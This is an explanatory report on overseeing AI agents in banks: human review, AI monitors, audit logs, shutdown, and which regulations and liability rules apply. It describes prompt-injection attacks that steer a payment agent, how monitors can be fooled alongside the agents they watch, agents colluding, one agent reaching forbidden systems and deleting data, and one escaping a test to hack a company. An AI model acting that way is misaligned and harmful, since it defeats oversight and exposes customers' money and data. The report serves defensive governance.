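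- **AI-in-the-loop:** software watches the system and raises alerts, and people respond to them.
- **Human-in-command:** people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits. The Board intended this mainly for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

The draft also covers "kill switches", which halt or restrict a system, and ways for customers to appeal against the system's decisions. For agents that handle money, it suggests that one or two people approve any transaction above a set value. A firm could also deny its agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person must carry out each transaction.

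According to the Board, a common misconception about AI is that human involvement ensures effective oversight. Reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The Board also recommended that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be those who built it.

### What changed in the final report

The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. Earlier that year, an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that worried policymakers. According to Reuters' account in The Express Tribune, the final text calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. In June, approval "at appropriate checkpoints" had been one of many examples of possible limits on agents.

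A trigger for human intervention is most useful if software can apply it without relying on the agent's judgement, such as a refund above £50 or a second refund in one month. The June draft also mentioned a low confidence score as a trigger. This is reasonable for ordinary errors but weak against an attack, because text that manipulates an agent into sending money may also raise its confidence score.

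The Board dropped its June advice to adapt personnel controls to agents as though they were "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement because an agent that has handled 500 complaints well may still follow an instruction hidden in the next one, whereas a manager can reasonably trust a new employee with the same record.

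Other changes seem smaller, because the June draft had already recommended least privilege and identifiers for agents. According to *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), the final report introduces "least agency", which is close to least privilege, and recommends a unique identifier for every agent so that systems can tell agents from human users.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A blocked attempt of this kind is a good trigger for human review, because an agent doing routine work has little reason to make one.

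All 12 of the Board's practices are voluntary, and DIGIT reports that firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks.

In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had questioned the value of keeping a human in the loop. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. This is compatible with an emphasis on approval if a bank requires approval only for risky actions and remains accountable for the rest. Requiring approval for everything would be expensive, and people are not very good at rejecting the occasional wrong suggestion when most are right.

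### Why reviewers approve bad suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

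The least experienced radiologists correctly rated about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

The same percentages may not apply to a bank. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, while someone reviewing an email can check the recipient against the address on the customer's record. But software can do that check more reliably, so a sensible bank would automate it, leaving people the decisions that depend more on judgement, such as whether a customer's story is plausible.

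The difference between the radiologists is also relevant to workforce deskilling, another risk DIGIT lists in the final report. A fraud analyst who spends most of the day approving an agent's conclusions gets less practice at investigating cases. After a few years, the bank may have fewer people who can recognise a bad conclusion.

The Financial Stability Board proposes rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and investigating reviewers who approve everything without changes. A high approval rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the agent may be right most of the time. A bank could mix in test cases it knows are wrong and count how many each reviewer catches.

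Reviewers need to see the original evidence, because planted text can influence a model's summary, as it did in Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs. The review screen could show the payment, the customer's record and the source of each claim, and hold back the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has formed a view.

### How many reviewers a bank needs

Suppose a bank's agents take 50,000 actions a day and send 2% of them to employees for review, and each review takes four minutes. That makes 1,000 reviews a day, or about 67 hours of work. If each employee reviews for seven hours a day, the bank needs nearly ten people.

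The number of reviewers is *N* × *r* × *t* / *h*, where *N* is the number of actions, *r* the share that needs review, *t* the time for each review and *h* the time each person works. Changing only the share gives these results:

| Share sent for review | Reviews a day | Hours of review | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 500 | 33 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 67 | 9.5 |
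| 5% | 2,500 | 167 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 3,333 | 476 |

A small change to an approval threshold can greatly change the reviewers' workload. If many refunds are between £30 and £50, lowering the limit from £50 to £30 might raise the share needing approval from 2% to 5%. The bank would then need 24 reviewers. If it kept the original ten, each review would have to average about 100 seconds instead of four minutes, so the stricter limit could make the checks worse.

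Even ten reviewers would barely be enough, because they would be busy 95% of the time. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven minutes before a review starts. With 12 reviewers, the wait falls to about 35 seconds. A seven-minute wait hardly matters for a refund, but it would be awkward for a customer trying to make an instant payment. Agents also work at night, so the bank has to staff a night shift or make some customers wait until morning.

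An attacker may try to overload the reviewers. A thousand emails written to trigger a review would double the workload in this example, at almost no cost to the sender. If the bank responds by raising the threshold for review or telling reviewers to hurry, an attack is more likely to succeed. Grouping requests that share a sender, payee or wording would let one reviewer reject many at once.

### Using AI to monitor AI

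The bank would need 476 people to review all 50,000 actions, so giving the work to another model is appealing. That model could read every action and hold suspicious ones before they take effect. The Financial Stability Board accepted in June that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, although the firm and its staff remain accountable.

A monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks. Suppose 1% of attacks get past the agent and the monitor misses 10% of all attacks. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks succeed. But the attacks that get past the agent may also be especially likely to get past the monitor. If the monitor misses 60% of those, 0.6% of attacks succeed. A bank should therefore measure how well its monitor detects attacks that have already got past the agent, because the monitor's detection rate across all attacks may be misleading.

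The evidence is mixed on whether a monitor shares the weaknesses of the model it watches. Attacks in the Gray Swan competition often carried over between models, so buying the monitor from a different supplier would give only partial protection. In LLMail-Inject, wording that evaded the detectors tended to work less well on the assistant, but some teams still found wording that both got past a second language model and steered the assistant.

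A monitor that reads the same hostile email as the agent can also follow instructions in it. The bank could instead show the monitor only structured facts, such as the tool, the amount, the recipient and the number of records opened. Those fields would leave little room for hidden instructions, but the monitor could not check whether a customer's explanation made sense. Using one monitor that reads the email and another that sees only the structured facts would catch more attacks than using either alone.

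The monitor's powers matter more than its accuracy. If it can only pause actions, an attacker who fools it is no better off than if the monitor didn't exist, provided the bank has not relaxed its other checks. If it can approve actions that would otherwise go to an employee, an attacker who fools it avoids human review. The Financial Stability Board warns that agents may collude with one another, which is a good reason not to let the agent send messages to its monitor or write to the monitor's memory.

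### What an investigator needs

The Financial Stability Board recommends recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the outcome, including whether the agent considered its task complete. If a customer complains that the agent told her a fraudulent payment was genuine, these records could help explain the error, which the final email alone would not.

Devin, who responded to the consultation as an individual, argued that existing rules and initiatives do not specify what evidence a firm needs to verify, reconstruct and defend a decision made with AI. For the disputed-payment agent, a useful record would contain:

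- the full text of the context at each step, with the source of every part;
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions in use at the time;
- each tool request and the reply, as logged by the system that received the request;
- the agent's identity and the access token it used;
- the result of any runtime check, such as SAFR's decision to escalate, and who approved the action, when, and on what evidence.

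The bank has to save this information during the run, because running the same case again may produce a different answer, and the supplier may have changed the model without telling the bank. The agent's written reasoning can help an investigator find where a run went wrong, but a prompt injection may have influenced it, so logs from the systems that received the agent's requests are better evidence of what it did.

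A bank should store these logs where neither the agent nor anyone who steals its token can alter them. The Salesloft Drift attackers deleted records of their queries, although they left the main logs intact. The logs will also contain customers' data and the attacker's original text. An investigator who asks another AI agent to summarise them exposes that agent to the same attack.

### What shutdown leaves unrepaired

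The Financial Stability Board describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. A bank that suspects prompt injection could remove the agent's refund and email tools but let it keep drafting replies for employees to check. A partial shutdown would also limit the damage if an attacker set off false alarms to deprive customers of the service.

Shutting the agents down completely requires staff who can take over their work. If each of the 50,000 actions took an employee four minutes, the bank would again need 476 people. The real number would be lower because many of those actions are lookups that an employee would not do separately. Even so, a bank that has cut its complaints team may hesitate to shut the agents down.

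Stopping the model also does not stop an attacker who has copied its access token. After a serious attack on the disputed-payment agent, recovery might go as follows:

1. The bank stops new runs and holds any emails and payments that have not yet left.
2. It cancels the agent's access tokens and any others that the attacker may have reached.
3. Investigators search the logs for every run that read the hostile text, including runs by other agents that received it.
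4. Staff restore altered records, reopen wrongly closed fraud alerts and delete false notes from the agent's memory.
5. The bank asks other banks to return stolen payments, and warns customers who received false advice or whose data it has lost.

The order matters. If the attacker has changed a customer's email address, a warning sent before step 4 could go to the attacker.

Some of the harm will remain after the bank shuts down the agent and tries to reverse its actions. The recipient of an instant payment may have moved the money before the bank asked for it back. A suspect who has learned of an investigation can destroy evidence, and a criminal who has copied a customer's payment history can use it in scam calls for years. If the agent closed alerts wrongly, those decisions may already be in the training data for the bank's fraud-scoring model. The bank would then have to correct the labels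 and retrain the model, even though the attacker never accessed it.

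## What regulators require and who bears the loss

When a bank cannot recover money that its agent sent to a thief, payment law mostly determines whether the bank, the customer or a supplier bears the loss. Data-protection law plays a similar role when an agent leaks records. Financial regulators have begun to describe how banks should run agents, but much of their guidance is not binding.

### Law, guidance and voluntary frameworks

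A bank that breaks the law may face a fine, a lawsuit or an order to repay its customers. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator's inspectors look for, and a bank that departs from it may have to explain why. Banks don't have to follow voluntary frameworks, but a court might treat one as evidence of what a careful bank would have done.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) points out in *Frontier and agentic AI* that consultation papers describe proposals, not final standards, and that its own paper creates no supervisory requirements.

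| Place | Binding law | Supervisory guidance | Voluntary frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Security standards for customer data; Regulation E on electronic payments | SR 26-2 on model risk, which excludes agents | AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the national standards institute |
| United Kingdom | Consumer Duty; senior managers' rules; Payment Services Regulations; UK data-protection law | Examples of good practice and expectations for agents from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group |
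| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA); General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); AI Act | Guidelines from the EU's banking authority | The EFR paper's list of controls |
| Singapore | MAS notices on technology risk; data-protection law | AI risk guidelines, proposed in November 2025 | SAFR; MindForge toolkit |

The Financial Stability Board's practices are voluntary everywhere. Of the binding laws in the table, only the AI Act deals specifically with AI, and it contains little about the kind of agent that handles disputed payments.

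### United States

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance is OCC Bulletin 2026-13, or SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both.

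The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A fraud-scoring model fits that definition. If an American bank copied OCBC's system for finding money mules, the guidance would cover the model that scores customers but not the language model that explains the scores to analysts.

The exclusion of agents from the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has limited effect, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Another footnote says that a bank's ordinary risk management should guide its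 controls on any tool outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are still subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

The duty to protect customer data is firmer. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, regulators set security standards that require each bank to have a written security programme. The bank has to assess threats to customer information, consider controls that restrict access to authorised people, oversee its suppliers and plan for breaches. The standards are called "guidelines", but regulators can order a bank that falls short to submit a plan and can then enforce it. The standards contain no exception for AI. A bank that let an AI agent handling complaints read every customer's record would have trouble defending that choice if an attacker exploited the agent's access.

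A bank has to warn customers when someone has misused their sensitive information or probably will. A separate rule gives it 36 hours to tell its regulator about a computer-security incident that materially disrupts its business. A leak of records that causes no such disruption may not count.

American consumer-protection law also applies to AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the Federal Trade Commission holds companies responsible for what their agents do. The commission has no authority over banks, but bank regulators enforce the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

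In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including agents. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It would gather views without imposing duties, and any guidance based on the replies would come later.

### United Kingdom

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires banks to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial goals. A bank would struggle to argue that prompt injection is unforeseeable, because the National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate it.

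The senior managers' rules make named executives answerable for parts of the bank. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can take action against that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reuters reported in 2025 that the regulator would apply both sets of rules to banks' agents. The executive in charge of the disputed-payment agent would best show reasonable steps with records of how the bank tested the agent, limited its tools and responded to warnings.

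The FCA set out its latest position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the bank and its senior managers remain responsible whether the bank built the system or bought it. A bank must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls work in real time and under stress. Technology companies may need authorisation if their products start to arrange loans or move money.

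On 19 October, the FCA published a more practical text, *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. The regulator updated it on 1 December. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm expects closer supervision. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

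Operational resilience rules require a British bank to identify its important services and keep any disruption to them within limits it has set itself. If a bank relied on agents to handle urgent payment problems and had to shut the agents down, it would need another way to handle those problems within its limits.

On 30 October the FCA and the regulators of competition, data protection and communications published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, through their shared forum, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026). The statement explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which consumers use for themselves, so it has little direct bearing on an agent that a bank runs. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers on the same subject, in a letter that the DRCF (2026) also published.

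The DRCF's earlier foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, is more useful to a bank because it also considers businesses that deploy agents. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights the paper's advice that, under data-protection law, an agent should receive data on a need-to-know basis, as an employee would. The law firm calls excessive permissions "a gift to any adversary". Where a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, human involvement has to be more than a formality.

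### European Union

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to making least privilege a legal duty. It requires a bank to limit access to data and systems to what its approved functions need, and it makes the bank's management ultimately responsible for technology risk. It doesn't mention AI agents, but it applies to them because it covers all of a bank's information systems. A bank must also test its defences and report major incidents, with the first report due no later than 24 hours after discovery.

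DORA requires contracts with technology suppliers to include certain terms, such as rights to information and a way to end the service. Those terms would not have helped a bank that installed the fake Postmark package, because the package's publisher had no contract with anyone. The bank would have had to rely on its own checks.

The GDPR also requires a bank to process only the personal data that a task needs and to build that restriction into its systems. The "read account" tool that returned three months of transactions when the task needed one payment could break this rule even if no attacker ever used it. If a breach occurs, the bank normally has 72 hours to report it to the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

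The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its requirements apply only to systems in certain categories. In finance, the main high-risk category is systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (July 2026) expected the high-risk requirements to be delayed until December 2027. These requirements include resistance to poisoned data and to inputs designed to make a model err, so they are the closest the Act comes to a rule on prompt injection.

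Those requirements will still not apply to most of the agents that banks connect to email or fraud systems. The credit category explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and answering complaints is not on the high-risk list. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system is broader, but it does not require anyone to secure the system.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk, and expressly cover AI agents. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI systems, judge how much harm each could do and apply controls from design to retirement. Firms would have 12 months to comply after MAS issued the final version. Because these are only proposals, a bank should check what MAS has issued since.

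Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) would not be law even once final. A bank that breached them would face no direct penalty, but MAS could consider the breach when assessing the bank. Its notices on technology risk, however, are binding. They require banks to have controls that protect customer information from unauthorised access, and to report a serious incident to MAS within an hour of discovering it.

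The MindForge toolkit came from MAS's work with banks, insurers and technology companies. It offers practical advice on setting up AI risk management, a wider subject than SAFR's runtime checks.

### Do agents need their own technical rules?

British regulators have been the clearest in defending general duties over AI-specific rules. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* quotes Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, saying that existing rules have "enough regulatory bite" to make new ones for AI unnecessary. *The Mills Review*, led by Sheldon Mills and published by the FCA in July 2026, also recommended no AI-specific regulation.

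A duty to prevent harm covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while a detailed rule can become obsolete or encourage banks to do only what it lists. The bank in Blue41's two-cent test already had filters against prompt injection, so it would have met a rule requiring them, and the attack would still have worked. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, similarly argues that regulators left agents out of SR 26-2 because a fixed framework could not keep up with the technology, and that banks still have to govern them.

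Critics reply that general duties leave banks unsure what is required until something goes wrong. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that British regulators' "wait and see" approach exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. According to Latham & Watkins, the committee also found that firms had "little practical clarity" on how to apply existing rules. The regulators rejected the criticism but agreed to publish more guidance, which became the October examples. In the United States, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves.

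According to the Latham & Watkins article that LawFuel published, firms have welcomed the FCA's long-standing refusal to write AI-specific rules but have struggled to work out how existing rules apply to new uses of AI. The Mills Review acknowledged some of this difficulty and, according to Freshfields (2026), expects the senior managers' rules and the Consumer Duty to come under growing pressure as AI acts more independently. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects both to be clarified rather than replaced.

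General duties also don't settle matters that banks have to agree on. If a customer's agent asks a bank to pay a bill, the bank needs to know which agent it is, who authorised it and what it may do. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the United Kingdom has no definition of an agent's identity, and that the Mills Review raised concerns that separate commercial standards would not work together. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents with duties like those of a fiduciary, who has to act in a client's interest (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). Supporters of general duties can answer that industry groups often write technical standards faster than legislators. But banks can ignore a voluntary standard, and those that need it may be the most likely to do so.

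Enforcement may show whether the British approach works. Lawyers told Law360 (*FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*) that they expect the regulator to act on failings it found at more than 200 financial firms. The regulator identified these failings under existing rules, which is some evidence for the approach, but their scale suggests that many firms did not know what the rules required or did not follow them.

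Specific technical rules can last, as some in payment law have. European rules on strong customer authentication do not name a product, so banks could move from text messages to fingerprint readers under the same rules. Regulators could write similar rules for agents. They might require each agent to have its own identity, or require the system that holds a customer's phone number, rather than the model, to enforce the check before the number is changed. A rule that specified a filter or a benchmark score would probably become outdated. Until regulators write rules that last, general duties are adequate for punishing careless banks but give banks little help in deciding how much control is enough.

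### Who pays when an agent sends money

American and British law both protect customers much better against payments they didn't agree to than against payments a thief tricked them into making. The examples below involve a consumer's account and a bank's own agent.

| What happens | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends her money without her instruction | The bank | The bank, most likely |
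| The agent shows a fake login page and a thief uses her password | The bank, unless she was grossly negligent | The bank, if she reports it in time |
| The agent gives her false advice and she pays a thief herself | Mostly the two banks, up to a limit | Usually the customer |
| She asks the agent to pay a bill and planted text changes the payee | Unsettled, but probably the bank | Unsettled, but probably the bank |
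| A dishonest customer tricks the agent into a refund | The bank | The bank |

In Britain, under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. If a bank's agent makes a payment without her consent, the bank has to refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud. If the bank claims that she did consent, it has to produce evidence. A log showing that the agent presented a valid access token would prove only that the bank's own software made the request.

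American law reaches a similar result less directly. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts without the consumer's authority and that brings her no benefit. The definition excludes transfers that the bank or its employee initiates, which could include those made by its AI agent. The customer still has a remedy, because the regulation separately treats an "incorrect" transfer from her account as an error the bank must correct. She has to report the error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank then generally has 10 business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the money back.

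The fake login page resembles Blue41's test, in which the bank's own assistant displayed the phishing message. A British bank could refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent with her password, but negligence would be hard to argue if the request for it appeared in the bank's own app. In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access by fraud, and a customer's carelessness does not increase her liability.

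The two countries differ most when the customer makes the payment herself. Suppose planted text leads the disputed-payment agent to tell her that a "safe account" is genuine, and she moves £3,000 there. This is authorised push payment fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who fall for it, if the payment stayed within the country. The limit was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, and the receiving bank pays it half of the reimbursement. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring its specific warnings, but in this case the bank's agent told her the account was genuine.

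In the United States, the customer would usually bear the same £3,000 loss, because Regulation E does not treat a transfer she started herself as unauthorised. Some payment networks reimburse victims of certain impersonation scams under their own rules. She could also sue the bank for misleading her. A Canadian tribunal accepted a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind American or British courts, and a ruling on a small air fare claim is weak support for a large fraud claim.

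Deciding who bears the loss is hardest when fraud alters a customer's genuine request. For example, a customer uploads an invoice and asks the bank's agent to pay it, but hidden text replaces the plumber's account number with a thief's. The customer can argue that she consented only to paying the plumber. The bank can reply that it paid the account number in the document she supplied, since British rules generally protect a bank that follows the number a customer provides. The outcome would depend largely on whether the agent or the customer chose that number, and on what she saw before the money left. If the bank showed her the new payee and she confirmed it, the payment would look more like deception than an unauthorised transfer. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator expects firms to establish how customers authorise transactions and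 whether they understand how much authority they have given an AI system. Keeping records of both would also give a bank better evidence in such a dispute.

### Who pays when an agent reveals data

The financial loss from a data leak is rarely obvious. If the disputed-payment agent emailed a customer's transactions to the fake shop, she might lose nothing that day, then lose her savings months later to a phone scammer who knew what she had bought. She would have to connect the scam to the leak, which is difficult when other companies have also leaked her details.

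European law makes it somewhat easier for a customer to claim compensation after a data leak. Under the GDPR she can claim for distress as well as for money lost. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a justified fear that data will be misused can count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data has to prove its security was appropriate. A leak does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. A bank that had restricted the agent to one customer's record would therefore have a better defence than one that had relied on instructions to the model.

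Regulators can also fine the bank up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, but that money does not go to the customers. In October 2025 Britain's data-protection regulator fined Capita, an outsourcing company, £14 million over a theft of 6.6 million people's data, or roughly £2 a person. If the agent reveals a suspicious-activity report to a suspect, the bank may also have broken the laws that keep such reports secret.

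American customers have fewer options. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not let them sue the bank for poor security, so they usually rely on state law. In federal court they also have to show concrete harm, and a leaked payment history may not have caused any yet.

### What a bank can recover from its suppliers

After repaying its customers, a bank may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, the connector or the model. How much it recovers depends mainly on the contract. If a bank loses £2 million and its contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of £200,000, the bank bears at least £1.8 million. Fault is also harder to prove for a prompt injection than for a stolen token, because the supplier can argue that it warned the bank of the risk and that the bank chose which tools to connect.

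Rossini argued in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026) that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop models. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people to prove that an AI system had harmed them, but according to AIhub the proposal has since been withdrawn. The EU's new product liability law covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer could not use it to recover stolen money from a model's developer.

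Governments have done more to supervise important suppliers than to make them pay for losses. In July 2026 the British Treasury designated its first critical suppliers, which lets financial regulators oversee the services those companies provide to banks. This could prevent some failures, but it does not give a bank's customers a claim against the suppliers. Insurance may not cover the losses either. American Banker cites a report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies left significant gaps in cover.

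### When the agent belongs to the customer

Some banks' terms hold customers liable for what their own agents do. The reasoning is that the customer chose the agent and gave it her login, so the bank could not inspect it or limit its tools. The customer could therefore bear the loss if a prompt injection succeeds against her agent, even though the bank would have to pay if the same attack succeeded against its own.

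Under Regulation E, a customer who gives another person the means to use her account is generally responsible for that person's transfers, even those that exceed her permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. This gives American banks some support for holding customers responsible for an AI agent's transfers, but the rule was written with people in mind, and it is uncertain how a court would apply it to software that a stranger had hijacked. A bank also cannot use its terms to remove rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers, so a broad liability clause may protect the bank less than its wording suggests.

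In Britain, who bears the loss depends partly on how the agent connects to the account. If a customer pays through an authorised payment provider, her bank has to refund an unauthorised payment first and can then claim the money from the provider. If the agent logs in with her password instead, that arrangement doesn't apply, and the bank may argue that she was grossly negligent in sharing the password. Albu reports that the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments from customers' agents, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. According to Business Quarter, the regulator says customers can keep control by approving each transaction or by letting the agent act only within limits set in advance.
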